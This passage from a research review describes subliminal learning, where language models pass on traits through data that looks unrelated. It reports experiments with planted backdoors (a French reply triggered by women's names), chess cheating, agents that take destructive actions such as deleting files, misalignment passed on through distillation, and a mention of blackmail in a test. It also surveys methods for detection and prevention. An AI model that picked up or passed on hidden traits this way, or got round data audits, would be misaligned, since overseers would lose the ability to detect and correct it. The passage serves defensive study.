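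When trained on insults about dolphins, the student of the dolphin-loving teacher named dolphins as its favourite 18.1 percentage points more often than the control student did. When the sentences had nothing to do with animals, the difference was 19.1 points. For eagles, the differences were 12.8 points with insults and 11.1 without. The control student was trained on just as many insults about dolphins and its preference hardly changed (from 31.8% before training to 34.4% after), so frequent mention of dolphins does not explain the result.

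The text's opinion of dolphins thus had almost no effect, while the teacher's prompt had a large one. However, Gisler and colleagues did not test a teacher that hated dolphins, so the experiment cannot show whether the teacher passed on a preference for dolphins or only the concept of them. They also chose dolphins and eagles for the insults because these had transferred well through neutral sentences, whereas elephants and wolves had gained only two to three points and owls had shown no statistically significant gain.

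### Effects on images

In Qwen3-VL, a vision encoder turns each image into vectors, and the language model processes these alongside the words. Training on numbers changes only the language model, so any change in how Qwen3-VL responds to images must come from the language model.

To measure one, the researchers behind *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* first found the direction d from the base model's average activations for photos of other animals to its average for photos of cats. They then showed the base model and a cat student 160 unrelated images, such as scenes and clouds, and calculated

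shift = (h_student − h_base) · d / |d|²

where each h is the average over the unrelated images. A shift of 1 would mean that clouds had moved as far toward cats as photos of cats lie from photos of other animals.

Of 56 students whose teachers had various traits, 53 shifted toward their teacher's trait. The average shift for animals and colours was about 0.05, compared with almost exactly zero for students of a teacher without a trait. How far students shifted hardly depended on whether the teacher loved, hated or thought about the trait. A prompted teacher shifted two to eight times as much as its students, depending on the kind of trait.

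A student can also affect the images that another program makes. The image generator Qwen-Image uses the same Qwen3-VL model to process its prompts, so the researchers could replace that model with a student and leave the rest of the generator unchanged. With a cat student, the share of images showing a cat rose by 8.9 percentage points for the prompt "My favorite cute creature." Owl students raised the share showing an owl by 7.9 points for "A creature of the night."

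Whether the teacher loved or hated cats again mattered less than its focus on cats. On prompts about a loved animal, the share of answers naming cats rose by 16.5 points for students of the cat-loving teacher and by 7.8 for students of the cat-hating teacher. On prompts about a hated animal, it rose by 25.2 and 15.1 points. If students of the cat-hating teacher had learned to hate cats, the gap between the groups should have narrowed or reversed on the hated-animal prompts, but it stayed about the same.

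Students with a favourite colour, pattern or art style had almost no effect on generated images, although their activations had shifted at least as far. This seems to be because the students add roughly the same vector to every token. Adding a cat student's average change to every token in the original model raised the share of cats by 7.2 points, slightly more than the cat students did on the same prompts. An even shift like this can change which animal appears, but getting a crimson dress requires a shift that falls mainly on the word "dress".

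This is good independent support for the account by Blank and colleagues, in which a prompted teacher's student learns something close to a steering vector. The students' average changes were also similar in direction to the effects of their own teachers' prompts (cosine 0.63). Prompts for different traits had very similar effects, so the researchers subtracted what the traits in each category had in common. After the subtraction, the cosine was 0.31 with the student's own teacher and −0.15 with the others.

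### Related traits

If a student acquires a concept, similar concepts might become more likely too. Nief and colleagues' wolf students, which often answered "wolverine", were an early hint of this. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured it systematically for sets of 30 colours, animals and cities. For a student whose teacher had trait z, they calculated the gain of every possible answer z′ in the set:

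SL(z, z′) = mean over questions q of log [ P_student(z′ | q) / P_base(z′ | q) ]

Most earlier experiments report only whether the student picks up the same trait the teacher had. But when the teacher preferred emerald, the student's probability of answering "green" could grow by a larger factor than its probability of answering "emerald".

The researchers tested 30 combinations of model, type of trait and type of data, with 30 teachers in each. In 75.3% of these 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own trait. In 56.4%, an answer from the same group as the teacher's trait, such as a colour of similar hue, gained more. The teacher's trait still came first about a quarter of the time, compared with one time in thirty by chance.

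On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 0.01% to 0.1% counts as much as one from 1% to 10%, which can exaggerate the gains of rare answers. But the same general pattern appeared when Zhao and Zhong ranked the answers by their final probabilities. It also appeared in five models, and with chemical symbols, mathematics solutions and computer code in place of numbers. Early in training, students moved toward whole groups of similar traits, and later the effects became more specific.

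The pattern of gains also tests the proposed mechanisms. Zhao and Zhong added a steering vector derived from the teacher's prompt to the base model, and this partly predicted which answers would rise in Qwen2.5 students trained on ordinary lists. The correlation was 0.80 for colours and between 0.35 and 0.48 for cities, animals and trees. Two measures based on entangled numbers did much worse, with correlations from −0.13 to 0.28. All the number-based measures covered only the first number in each list, so they could have missed a signal in the later ones. Even so, the steering vector seems to better explain which traits rise together.

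These results show that near misses also occur with lists of numbers, which weakens an argument that the ordinary text used to train other students contained meaningful associations. The evidence was that some of those students came to prefer Eastern Orthodoxy when the teacher's trait was a love of Catholicism. If a student learns to shift along a direction that represents something like "green" as well as "emerald", it will give both answers more often, even if that direction is linked to the numbers only by accident.

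### Skills

A student model can already write about owls before it trains on any numbers, so subliminal learning might only make existing behaviour more common. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with a function that the student could not have learned before. They built a small neural network with random weights, four inputs, two hidden layers of 16 units and four outputs. The task is to predict the network's four outputs from four whole numbers between −50 and 50.

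The teacher, a copy of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, learned the task from 50,000 examples. It then continued 250,000 short lists of words and answered 10,000 ordinary instructions. The researchers removed every example that contained a digit or a word from the task's prompt.

The student trained on soft labels, the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens at each position. These could have directly revealed the teacher's habits with numbers, much as Hinton and colleagues' student learned about 3s from the probabilities for other digits. To prevent this, the researchers also removed digits, number words and task words from the soft labels and rescaled the remaining probabilities.

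They scored each set of predictions by

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is a correct output, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the average output. Perfect predictions score 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. The table includes two comparisons that used correct examples of the task, which the student never saw. One is a linear formula, and the other is a steering vector that the researchers trained directly on the task and added at one layer.

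| Method | Ordinary test inputs | Inputs halfway between whole numbers | Inputs written as words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Student | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Steering vector | 0.39 | 0.11 | −0.13 |
| Linear formula | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

The student scored 0.38, well below the teacher but above the linear formula, so it had learned some of the curved part of the function. Before training, the model answered in the right format, four whole numbers, for only 3 of 3,000 inputs.

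This is the strongest evidence that subliminal learning can transmit new information. The function was random, so no book or website in the pretraining data could have described it, and the model could not have produced it by using existing knowledge more often. Prompting did not work either. Even with 128 worked examples in the prompt, the original model did slightly worse than always guessing the average.

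The result is fragile, however. A student that trained on the teacher's sampled words instead of its probabilities learned the format but scored 0.00. Dubiński and colleagues also tried two other random networks, and reported the one with the strongest transfer as their main result. Students of the other two scored 0.21 and 0.25, slightly below the linear formulas' 0.27 and 0.26. All three students had clearly learned something about their functions, but only the one in the main result did better overall than a linear formula.

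The steering vector is an important comparison because of the theory that students learn little more than such a vector. It matched the student on ordinary inputs but did much worse than the student when the researchers added 0.5 to every input or wrote the numbers as words, which suggests that the student had learned something more general. But the researchers added the vector at only one layer and only at the last token of the question, and vectors at several layers might generalize better.

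The vector's success on ordinary inputs is surprising because the vector only shifts the activations of an otherwise unchanged model. It has 2,048 adjustable numbers, more than enough to describe a random network with 420 weights, but the base model must still have been able to compute something close to the function once the right vector was added. A student may therefore acquire a "new" skill partly by combining abilities it already has.

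The researchers also tested a skill the model already had in weak form, counting how often a letter appears in a list of 11 to 13 words. Ordinary hard labels were enough to transfer some of the teacher's skill. The original model counted correctly 27.3% of the time. A student trained on 11,000 of a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated instructions reached 44.1%, while a control student scored 26.6%. When both teacher and student used LoRA only on the attention layers, the student reached 59.8% and its teacher 95.2%.

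The best system prompt raised the original model's accuracy only to 29.8%. A trained steering vector raised it to 48.8%, but with the vector the model got every answer wrong when the correct count was between 11 and 15, a range absent from the vector's training. The better student was right on 11.1% of those questions, compared with 0.1% for the original model, so it had acquired some ability to generalize to larger counts that the vector did not reproduce.

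### Behaviour with a trigger

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when a trigger appears. To pass one on, a teacher has to transmit both the behaviour and its trigger. Dubiński and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B to answer in French when the prompt mentioned a woman's name and in English otherwise. These teachers then continued lists of numbers, which contained neither names nor French.

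After training on the teachers' probabilities for about 90,000 lists, the students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name, compared with 95.5% for the teachers. The students never did so for prompts with a man's name or no name. They answered in French on 20.2% of prompts with women's names that had not appeared in the teachers' training, so they had learned a general rule, not just a list of names.

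The three students' rates were 15.0%, 16.8% and 38.8%, but the rate never exceeded 1% when the researchers used LoRA on all layers instead of only the attention layers. Feng and colleagues likewise found that this trait transferred only when they restricted the student's changes. Dubiński and colleagues had also kept only the half of the lists most characteristic of the teacher, which probably strengthened the effect.

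Hard labels also worked, but with 4.5 million lists. The student first answered in French after about 3.4 million examples, and its rate of French answers peaked at 17.0% before falling to 8.5% by the end of training. In this version, the teacher's weights were unchanged, and a steering vector alone produced its French answers. A constant vector can evidently cause conditional behaviour, because the later layers can respond to it differently depending on the name in the prompt. The backdoor is therefore consistent with the steering vector account, even though it looks more complicated than a preference for owls.

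### Cheating and destructive actions

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether a tendency to cheat could pass to an agent, a model that carries out tasks over many steps. They used a chess game that the model could win only by cheating. The teacher, a copy of Qwen3.6-27B with a steering vector that made it cheat, won 90.6% of its games.

Students trained on the teacher's probabilities for 100,000 lists of numbers cheated or tried to cheat in 58.3% of games and won 43.2%. The model did so in 10.9% of games before training, and control students, whose teachers had either no vector or a random one of the same strength, did so in at most 7.3%. These controls make it very unlikely that number training in general, or damage from any strong vector, caused the cheating. Each of the three students played only 64 games, but their rates were similar (62.5%, 62.5% and 50.0%).

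Cheating at chess is a more worrying trait than a favourite animal, and it passed through data unrelated to chess. However, the original model already cheated sometimes, so the trait was not new to the student. The teacher's trait also came from a steering vector, and such traits generally transfer more easily than those that come from a prompt.

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, used data closer to what a developer might collect. They trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to delete files and accounts, then had it write 400 short plans for safe tasks such as producing a report. They discarded every plan that mentioned deletion or anything similar, and trained students on the rest. They then tested the students in 100 situations where deletion was possible but unnecessary, such as finding a suspicious file.

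The students chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. Some of this increase was unrelated to the teacher's trait. Students of a teacher trained on random harmless tasks reached 16.4%, apparently because they learned from the short plans to act without first looking into the problem. In a better control, the teacher was trained on the same tasks as the deleting teacher but with reversible actions such as archiving, and its students reached 6.9%.

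In a second test, the agents could investigate before acting, and their actions took effect. The students' attempts ended with something permanently destroyed 33.9% of the time, compared with 11.2% for the reversible teacher's students and 6.4% for the original model. The difference from the reversible teacher's students, the better control, is large, but rates varied widely between students. In the first test, the three students' rates were 59.8%, 37.8% and 8.8%.

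It is also unclear how subliminal this transfer was. The filter removed between 39% and 84% of the deleting teacher's plans but almost none of the control teachers', so the students trained on different selections of tasks, and those differences could have carried a signal. Dang and colleagues point out that transfer persisted in larger models, where the filter removed much less, so heavy filtering cannot be necessary for transfer. They could not identify what carried the trait.

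They also tried to pass on destructive behaviour that depended on a trigger phrase, but the students acquired none of it. This does not conflict with the French backdoor result, because here the teacher had learned its rule only weakly and the students had only a few hundred plans to learn from, compared with tens of thousands of lists in the French backdoor experiment.

### Misalignment

The first experiments showed that a misaligned teacher could pass on its harmful tendencies through numbers and mathematics. Later work has tested more kinds of data and training, and has measured transmission rates more carefully. Researchers usually create the teachers through emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one kind of bad answer, such as harmful medical advice, makes it give harmful answers on other subjects too.

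Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, made 12 teachers from each of three models. Each had learned to give bad answers in one subject (medicine, finance or sport) and one task (advice, tutoring, criticism or summaries). It then answered 240 harmless prompts on other topics, five times each. A judge model discarded answers that scored 60 or less out of 100 for being safe, truthful and helpful.

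The researchers trained students on what remained, with either hard or soft labels. They also tried a version of on-policy distillation in which the teacher supplies only one number for each token x the student has written, its log-probability. Training then reduces the average of

log π_θ(x | s) − log π_T(x | s)

where s is the text so far, π_θ the student's probability and π_T the teacher's. The student never sees a word that the teacher wrote. The table shows how often each model gave misaligned answers, averaged over all 12 kinds of teacher and all 12 kinds of question, in percent.

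| Model | Teacher | Hard labels | Soft labels | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 52.1 | 29.8 | 39.9 | 41.2 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 46.5 | 26.3 | 36.0 | 36.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 49.8 | 27.1 | 39.7 | 38.9 |

Soft labels passed on more misalignment than hard labels in every model, as expected, since they carry more information. On-policy distillation passed on about as much as soft labels, which is more surprising because the teacher supplies so little. When Askin and colleagues removed the student's occasional harmful answers before each training step, the final rates hardly changed. This suggests that the misalignment did not come mainly from the teacher reinforcing those answers by giving them high probability.

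These rates are high, but the data were less clearly unrelated to the trait than lists of numbers are. A misaligned model's advice could be slightly careless and still score above 60. Tests with mathematics are better evidence of transmission through unrelated data. The Llama teachers in these tests were misaligned in 83.3% of their answers to a smaller set of questions. Students trained on the teachers' filtered mathematics solutions gave misaligned answers 25.6% of the time with hard labels and 31.8% with soft labels, compared with 6.7% for the original model. Students trained on the teachers' answers to the general prompts were misaligned 57.6% of the time with hard labels and 71.5% with soft labels, even though there were far fewer of these answers.

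General text passed on much more misalignment than mathematics did, perhaps because it gave the teacher more chances to choose different words. The mathematics experiment had no control student, so part of the increase in misalignment could come from the training itself. Training alone seems unlikely to explain all of the increase, since students of aligned teachers stayed aligned after similar training in the first experiments.

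Soft labels also allowed students to learn from a teacher using text the teacher had not written. Students trained to match a misaligned teacher's probabilities on the dataset's own reference solutions gave misaligned answers 21.8% of the time. Those solutions came from a source that was not misaligned, so the signal must have been in the probabilities.

In another test, one model wrote the text and a different one supplied the probabilities. Both were copies of Qwen3-14B, one misaligned on medical tutoring and the other on summaries about sport. The table gives the students' average percentage of misaligned answers on four kinds of question.

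| Source of the probabilities | Text by the medical tutor | Text by the sport summarizer |
|---|---|---|
| Medical tutor | 52.8 | 51.7 |
| Sport summarizer | 12.8 | 16.4 |

Changing the teacher had a very large effect, and changing the writer had little. Askin and colleagues conclude that the teacher determines what kind of misalignment the student acquires and the data determine how much. This fits their soft-label results well but is harder to apply to hard labels, where the teacher can influence the student only through the text it writes.

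Good behaviour transferred even more completely. When the researchers trained badly misaligned Llama students on an aligned teacher's soft labels for the general prompts, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 75.3% to 0.4%. It fell to 3.3% when the text was the same kind of harmful answers that had misaligned the students. But this is closer to ordinary imitation than to subliminal learning, because nobody had removed the aligned teacher's good behaviour from its answers, and its low probabilities for harmful words trained the students quite directly to avoid them.

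## Detecting and preventing transmission

Askin and colleagues had a judge model discard unsafe answers before training, but the student models trained on the remaining answers still became misaligned. This kind of filter checks one sample at a time, so it misses a signal made up of slight differences in token choice across the whole dataset.

### Filtering

A stricter filter can help when the text has recognisable associations with the trait. In the experiments with ordinary text in *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, students named Catholicism as their favourite thing much less often when the researchers added a language model as a second filter after a keyword search. The students' attitudes still changed, however. The filter would also find no recognisable associations with the trait in a list of numbers.

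Removing data can even create a preference. Long and Paulo showed this by masking selected random numbers, but an ordinary filter is unlikely to have such a large effect by accident.

Filtering has also had disappointing results on a commercial model. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that most safety-relevant properties of Gemini seem to come from pretraining combined with supervised fine-tuning (training on example responses). However, Engels and Nanda (2026) report in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* that removing bad examples from the fine-tuning data often works surprisingly poorly.

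Engels and Nanda studied three traits that Gemini had after supervised fine-tuning and other models lacked: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived test. They traced the date confusion and the blackmail largely to the teacher, the model that had written the example responses. Having a different model write the responses to some small sets of prompts removed these two traits, but deleting the prompts did not, possibly because the different model's responses push the model being trained away from the trait, while deletion only leaves it with the teacher's other responses. Subliminal learning is one of seven explanations they discuss, and they still don't know which examples carry the traits.

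### Rewording, mixing and changing models

Paraphrasing might disrupt the signal by changing the teacher's choice of words. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, tested paraphrasing with mathematics solutions from teachers that had a preference for an animal, and in many cases the students still acquired the preference. But they describe rewording the prompts, which would leave the teachers' answers unchanged, so this is a weak test. Rewording the answers should disrupt the signal more, provided that the model doing it does not have the trait. Gisler and colleagues' teacher passed on its preference for dolphins through paraphrases that it wrote itself.

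Mixing in data from another source weakens the effect more predictably. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* replaced part of a set of 10,000 lists with random numbers or with lists from a teacher that had no preference. In general, the more lists were replaced, the less the student's preference changed. Egan and colleagues also mention consensus decoding, for cases where several datasets exist for the same task and only a minority carry a trait. This keeps the trait out of the answers but does not stop a student from acquiring it from an affected dataset.

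Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* that adding clean data can sometimes strengthen a hidden effect. An audit that checks each dataset separately may therefore miss what a model learns from the datasets combined.

When the training data is lists of numbers, the most effective way to reduce transmission is to build the student on a different base model from the teacher's, which usually makes transfer far weaker. Using a different base model offers less protection when the data is ordinary text. In *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, Gemma3 12B seemed as susceptible as Qwen3 14B, even though the teacher and student were different models.

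### Recovering the teacher's prompt from the data

An auditor who has only the training data and the base model can look for a system prompt that would explain the data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* does this with a method called SALVE (Search-Aided Latent Verbalization). Given requests x and responses y, it keeps the model's weights fixed and looks for the prompt s that minimizes

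L(s) = −mean log P(y | x, s)

Suppose the teacher wrote the data under the prompt s\*. With unlimited data,

L(s) − L(s\*) = mean over x of D( P(·|x, s\*) ‖ P(·|x, s) )

The Kullback–Leibler divergence D is never negative, so no prompt can fit the data better than the teacher's own, and under mild conditions every other prompt fits worse. A real dataset is finite and filtered, so this holds only approximately.

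There are too many possible prompts to try them all, so SALVE first uses gradient descent to train a soft prompt, a set of 128 vectors that replace the system prompt's tokens. It then asks the model, under this soft prompt, to repeat its system prompt in words. The answers are unreliable, so SALVE builds the text one sentence at a time. In each round, it scores 64 candidates by their loss on 256 training examples and keeps the best four.

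The researchers tested SALVE on number lists from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct teachers with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls, with five runs for each animal. The table compares SALVE's prompts with those from two other search methods.

| Prompt | Loss on unseen lists | Runs whose prompt names the animal | How often the model names the animal under the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's own | 0.410 | – | 98% |
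| Qwen's default | 0.516 | – | 5% |
| From GBDA | 0.452 | 0 of 20 | 9% |
| From LARGO | 0.449 | 7 of 20 | 38% |
| From SALVE | 0.437 | 18 of 20 | 88% |

GBDA uses gradients to search for text directly and finds gibberish that predicts the numbers fairly well. Like SALVE, LARGO turns a soft prompt into text, but it doesn't search sentence by sentence.

SALVE also recovered the animal from lists that had hardly changed the students trained on them, including lists from two Llama models. But these students did acquire preferences when the researchers added 16 random tokens or emojis to their system prompt, or trained only the matrix that turns tokens into vectors. So if an auditor trains a test student and sees no trait, the data may still transmit one under a different training method.

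The method was much less reliable when the teacher's trait came from a steering vector. In about a third of those runs, the search's candidates included a prompt that named the animal, but it selected another that fit the data better. A single prompt may not be able to describe everything that fine-tuning on such data would change.

To check for false positives, the researchers applied SALVE to preference examples chosen by logit-linear selection to transmit sycophancy or misalignment, and to preference examples chosen at random. A language model read each recovered prompt and made five guesses about how the student's behaviour would change, and a judge checked whether any guess matched the intended trait. For almost every student model, at least one of three runs on the selected examples scored highly. Runs on the random examples almost always produced generic prompts, with scores near zero.

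This is encouraging, but the score counts a false alarm only if it matches the trait the judge is looking for. An auditor who did not know the trait would also have to recognise which details were invented. For example, one prompt recovered from the sycophancy data contained a promise to compliment the user, followed by a warning about being "very judgmental about carbs".

### Comparing the student with its base model

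With access to both the student's and the base model's weights, an auditor doesn't need the training data. The weight lens, from *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, looks for the trait in the change that LoRA made to the weights. For each candidate word w, the researchers calculate a unit vector τ_w, the direction that distinguishes the base model's representation of that word from those of the other candidates. The word's score is

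s(w) = Σ_m |τ_wᵀ ΔW_m|²

where ΔW_m is the change to a matrix m that writes to the residual stream. A high score means that the change can produce a large shift along the word's direction.

The weight lens ranked the student's trait first among 12,688 English words for 24 of 30 students and in the top ten for all of them. For the other six, a closely related word came first, "kitten" for the cat students and "turquoise" for one teal student. Examining the students' answers was less effective. When the researchers ranked 30 possible answers by how much training had raised their log-probability, the trait came first for only 5 students, compared with 25 when the weight lens ranked the same 30 answers.

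The lens always ranks some word first, even for a student with no trait, so an auditor needs to know what score is high enough to be suspicious. The researchers compared each student's highest score with the highest scores of students trained on a neutral teacher's numbers. The comparison separated 54 students with traits from ten neutral ones almost perfectly, but an auditor would need similar neutral students to make it.

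The lens worked less well when the teacher hated something. The hated animal or colour wasn't among the top ten words for any of the 19 students of such teachers, though words such as "coward" and "stressful" were. In a revised version that used every layer, "disgusting" was the top word for all 19. Removing the direction of each top word in turn then revealed the hated thing for ten of them. A tendency to cheat or a backdoor might be even harder to identify, because there may be no single word for it.

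Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compare activations instead. They run the base and fine-tuned models on 10,000 samples of ordinary text and average the difference in middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens. They then translate this difference into likely words, or add it to the fine-tuned model as a steering vector. The one subliminal student they tested was a Qwen model from the original experiments that had acquired a preference for cats. Translating its activation differences gave words including "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and steering turned a joke about a barista and a physicist into text about cat coffee.

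An agent built on GPT-5 was given these results and asked to work out what each of 33 models had learned. It was more than twice as good at identifying the general subject as agents that could only chat with the models. However, mixing ordinary pretraining data into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the readable traces, so the method may work much better on narrowly trained experimental models than on a commercial model trained on a broad mixture of data.

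Egan and colleagues use several students of the same teacher. Their method, STIFLE, fine-tunes the same base model separately on different datasets the teacher wrote, such as code and summaries. It assumes that the teacher's trait changes the weights in much the same way every time, while useful abilities vary from task to task. If Δ̄ is the average weight change and S measures how the changes vary around it, the estimated direction of the trait is

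û = S⁻¹Δ̄ / |S⁻¹Δ̄|

Suppose the students move an average of 1 unit along the trait's direction, with a variance of 0.01, and an average of 5 units along the direction for coding ability, with a variance of 4. The average change is mostly along the coding direction. If the two vary independently, applying S⁻¹ divides each average by its variance, giving 100 for the trait and 1.25 for coding.

STIFLE recovered animal preferences in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without any labels. Exaggerating the direction it found made the model mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, and removing that direction suppressed the preference with almost no loss of performance. But STIFLE always returns some direction, so an auditor still has to check whether it represents a trait.

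Egan and colleagues argue that traits the method misses because they transfer inconsistently pose little threat. That seems too reassuring, since a developer might train on the one kind of data that does transmit such a trait.

In *GhostBusters*, Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda likewise report an unsupervised method, GradDiff, that identified traits planted in ordinary text. They developed it using datasets from teachers with and without the trait.

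### Mitigations during training

Several ways to block a trait during training require the developer to know what the trait is. For example, Kitkana and Arora's method removes the part of each training step that is aligned with the trait's gradient, so it works only if the developer can calculate that gradient. Removing the teacher's steering vector or masking divergence tokens also requires information about the trait.

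In inoculation prompting, the developer adds the prompt that produces the trait to the student's training examples, then removes it after training. If the teacher got its trait from that prompt and shares the student's base model, the prompted student already predicts the data as well as it can, so training should change its weights very little. A prompt recovered by SALVE might let developers use this method against an unknown trait.

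Egan and colleagues say that all existing defences require knowing the trait, but liminal training, introduced by Yanagisawa and colleagues, does not. It adds a penalty for moving away from the base model's predictions on the teacher's text:

loss = ordinary training loss + λ · D( P_base ‖ P_student )

In the main experiments, λ is 1 during the first of three passes through the data and then falls steadily to zero. The table shows changes from the base model in percentage points, averaged across five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The animal probabilities are also averaged over training.

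| Measure | Neutral data | Animal-loving teacher's data | Same data with liminal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the animal, number lists | +0.03 | +3.0 | +0.2 |
| Probability of the animal, mathematics solutions | −0.17 | +3.32 | +0.85 |
| Accuracy on mathematics problems | +25.2 | +23.0 | +22.2 |

Liminal training removed most of the unwanted change with little average loss in performance, but results varied. Gemma3-4B still showed an unwanted increase of 4.1 points after training on mathematics solutions, down from 13.3, and Llama3-8B lost 7.3 points of its improvement in mathematics. Freezing some of the student's layers also requires no knowledge of the trait, but it only partly reduced transfer, and accuracy fell further as the researchers froze more layers.

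Applying the penalty early worked better than applying it late. With λ at 1 and probabilities computed at the ordinary temperature of 1, the ideal student would predict the average of the teacher's and base model's probabilities, so the penalty reduces imitation of the teacher but doesn't eliminate it. This is only a rough guide, because the actual penalty uses a temperature of 2. By the end of training, the penalty is gone and the student is only imitating the teacher, so the trait might return with longer training.

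A penalty can also make transmission worse, as Feng and colleagues' penalty on large LoRA weights did. Liminal training instead limits how far the student's predictions move toward the teacher's. Even an early penalty may not be enough in every setting. The one Kitkana and Arora tried had only a small effect on their digit classifiers.

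## What the effect shows about where a model's character is stored

Filters find nothing to remove from a list of numbers, yet the student still changes. It is tempting to conclude that a model's preferences and temperament lie somewhere in its weights that words do not reach. In steps, the argument is:

1. The training data contain nothing about the trait.
2. A student trained on the data acquires the trait.
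3. Data with no content about the trait can have this effect only because of something already in the student's weights.
4. A model's character therefore lies in the structure of its weights, below the level of anything a person could read in the training data.

The last step doesn't follow from the other three, which are also less secure than they look.

### What the data contain

The first step is true for a person reading the lists. But an owl-loving teacher's lists must differ statistically from a neutral teacher's, or training on either would have the same effect. It is still unclear whether this difference has anything to do with owls.

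Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, tested this with OLMo-3-7B. The post-trained version wrote lists of numbers under various system prompts, such as ones about loving owls or trains. Amram then gave each list to the version that had only been pretrained, after a short plain-English description of the assistant that had supposedly written it. Amram scored each list with a version of the preference gap, the list's log-probability under one description minus its log-probability under another, and added up the scores for 30 lists.

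For comparison, Amram asked the post-trained OLMo and GPT-4.1 directly which of the two prompts had produced each list. The table shows how often a set of lists from the first teacher scored higher than a set from the second, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The teachers in the last row had a secret desire either to harm the user or to become the user's closest friend.

| Teachers compared | Pretrained OLMo with descriptions | Post-trained OLMo, asked directly | GPT-4.1, asked directly |
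|---|---|---|---|
| Owls and trains | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Owls and eagles | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Owls and no prompt | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Secret harm and secret friend | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.45 |

Although the pretrained model had never been trained as an assistant, a sentence about owls changed its probabilities for numbers in much the same way as the prompt had changed the teacher's. The post-trained model's 0.02 means that it separated the two kinds of list almost perfectly but linked the wrong kind to owls.

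The link also depends to some extent on meaning. In a related test on owl and train lists, Amram got a score of 0.91 with a description of an owl lover, 0.85 with a bird lover, and 0.72 to 0.73 with a lover of dogs or of animals in general. Lists from Qwen2.5 showed little of this pattern, and the secret intentions could not be read from numbers. Still, the owl lists contain information about owls for a model that has the right description to compare them with.

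### What the student acquires

The second step is true only in a weak sense of "trait". *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* reports that students of a cat-hating teacher named cats as an animal they loved, and Nief and colleagues found that a preference could largely disappear under a different system prompt. *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* measures transfer by how often a student mentions owls when asked for a short story. Training increased these mentions, but an owl in a story suggests only that the topic comes up more easily.

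A student can also pick up a signal from its teacher without showing the teacher's trait in tests of behaviour. When Amram trained students on the teachers' output, the owl students named owls in at most 2% of their answers. Students of the teacher with a secret desire to harm were no more harmful than control students, yet the pretrained model could distinguish their answers from those of the secret friend's students, with a score of 0.92. Amram trained only one student of each kind, so these results are weak evidence about how often students fail to acquire a trait.

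### The route and the trait

The third step applies to all training data. Training on the sentence "I love owls" changes a model's answers about animals only because the model's weights already connect those words to many others. In a network with random weights, the same training would teach little more than the order of the words. Number lists are unusual because the connections they rely on are often specific to one base model.

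In most of these experiments, the teacher's love of owls comes from a system prompt, not from its weights. The weights give the model the ability to behave like an owl lover, and either a prompt or fine-tuning can make it use that ability. So the question of where the trait is can mean either where the model stores the ability or what makes the model use it now.

Another problem with the fourth step is that it treats how a trait reaches the student and what form it takes there as the same thing. Hadley and Gultepe make the best case that the route is meaningless. They compare the teacher to a random network when it writes numbers. On their account, a prompt about lions and one about tigers need not produce similar lists. They suggest that some important structures in a model may have no simple explanation.

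That account is too strong for the colours, cities and animals Zhao and Zhong studied. In Qwen2.5, prompts about similar colours tended to change the probabilities of numbers in similar ways. The more similar these changes were for two prompts, the more a student of one prompt's teacher tended to gain the other teacher's trait. The correlation was 0.63 for colours and between 0.28 and 0.36 for cities, animals and trees.

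This doesn't rule out accidental links. Two similar prompts probably shift the model's activations in similar directions. If small shifts change the scores of numbers roughly in proportion, similar shifts will favour many of the same numbers. The link between green and 47 might be arbitrary, but if the model has learned it, it will probably associate emerald with 47 too.

The traits a student picks up seem even more closely tied to meaning. Zhao and Zhong grouped traits, such as cities by region and colours by hue, and measured how strongly each group's teachers raised the other groups' traits in students. They repeated this in five models, each trained on its own numbers. The typical correlation between two models' patterns was 0.72 for cities, 0.59 for colours and 0.46 for animals. In Qwen2.5, random tokens gave much the same pattern as numbers, so the pattern probably reflects how models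 represent cities, colours and animals.

The way a trait passes between models may also depend partly on meaning. In *Mechanisms of Subliminal Learning*, Boonbandansook, Chooi and colleagues told a model to love a number entangled with a particular animal, which raised the probability that it would name that animal as its favourite from 1% to 93%. The effect remained strong when they wrote the number in Roman, Chinese or Thai numerals. These numerals use different tokens, so the model must have connected the animal with something more general than the usual digits. But this experiment used prompts, and training may use other connections.

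### A repertoire of characters

If the student moves toward something the model could already represent, subliminal learning may work by selecting among characters the model learned in pretraining. A small push may then be enough to select one. Marks and colleagues give the fullest statement of this idea, which they apply to AI assistants in general. They predict that training an assistant on a response makes it more like the sort of character who would give that response. For instance, training a model to insert security flaws into code can make it express a wish to harm people, because someone who sabotages code is more likely to be malicious in other ways.

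In the strictest version, which they consider somewhat too strong, fine-tuning works like updating a probability on new evidence:

P(character | data) ∝ P(character) × P(data | character)

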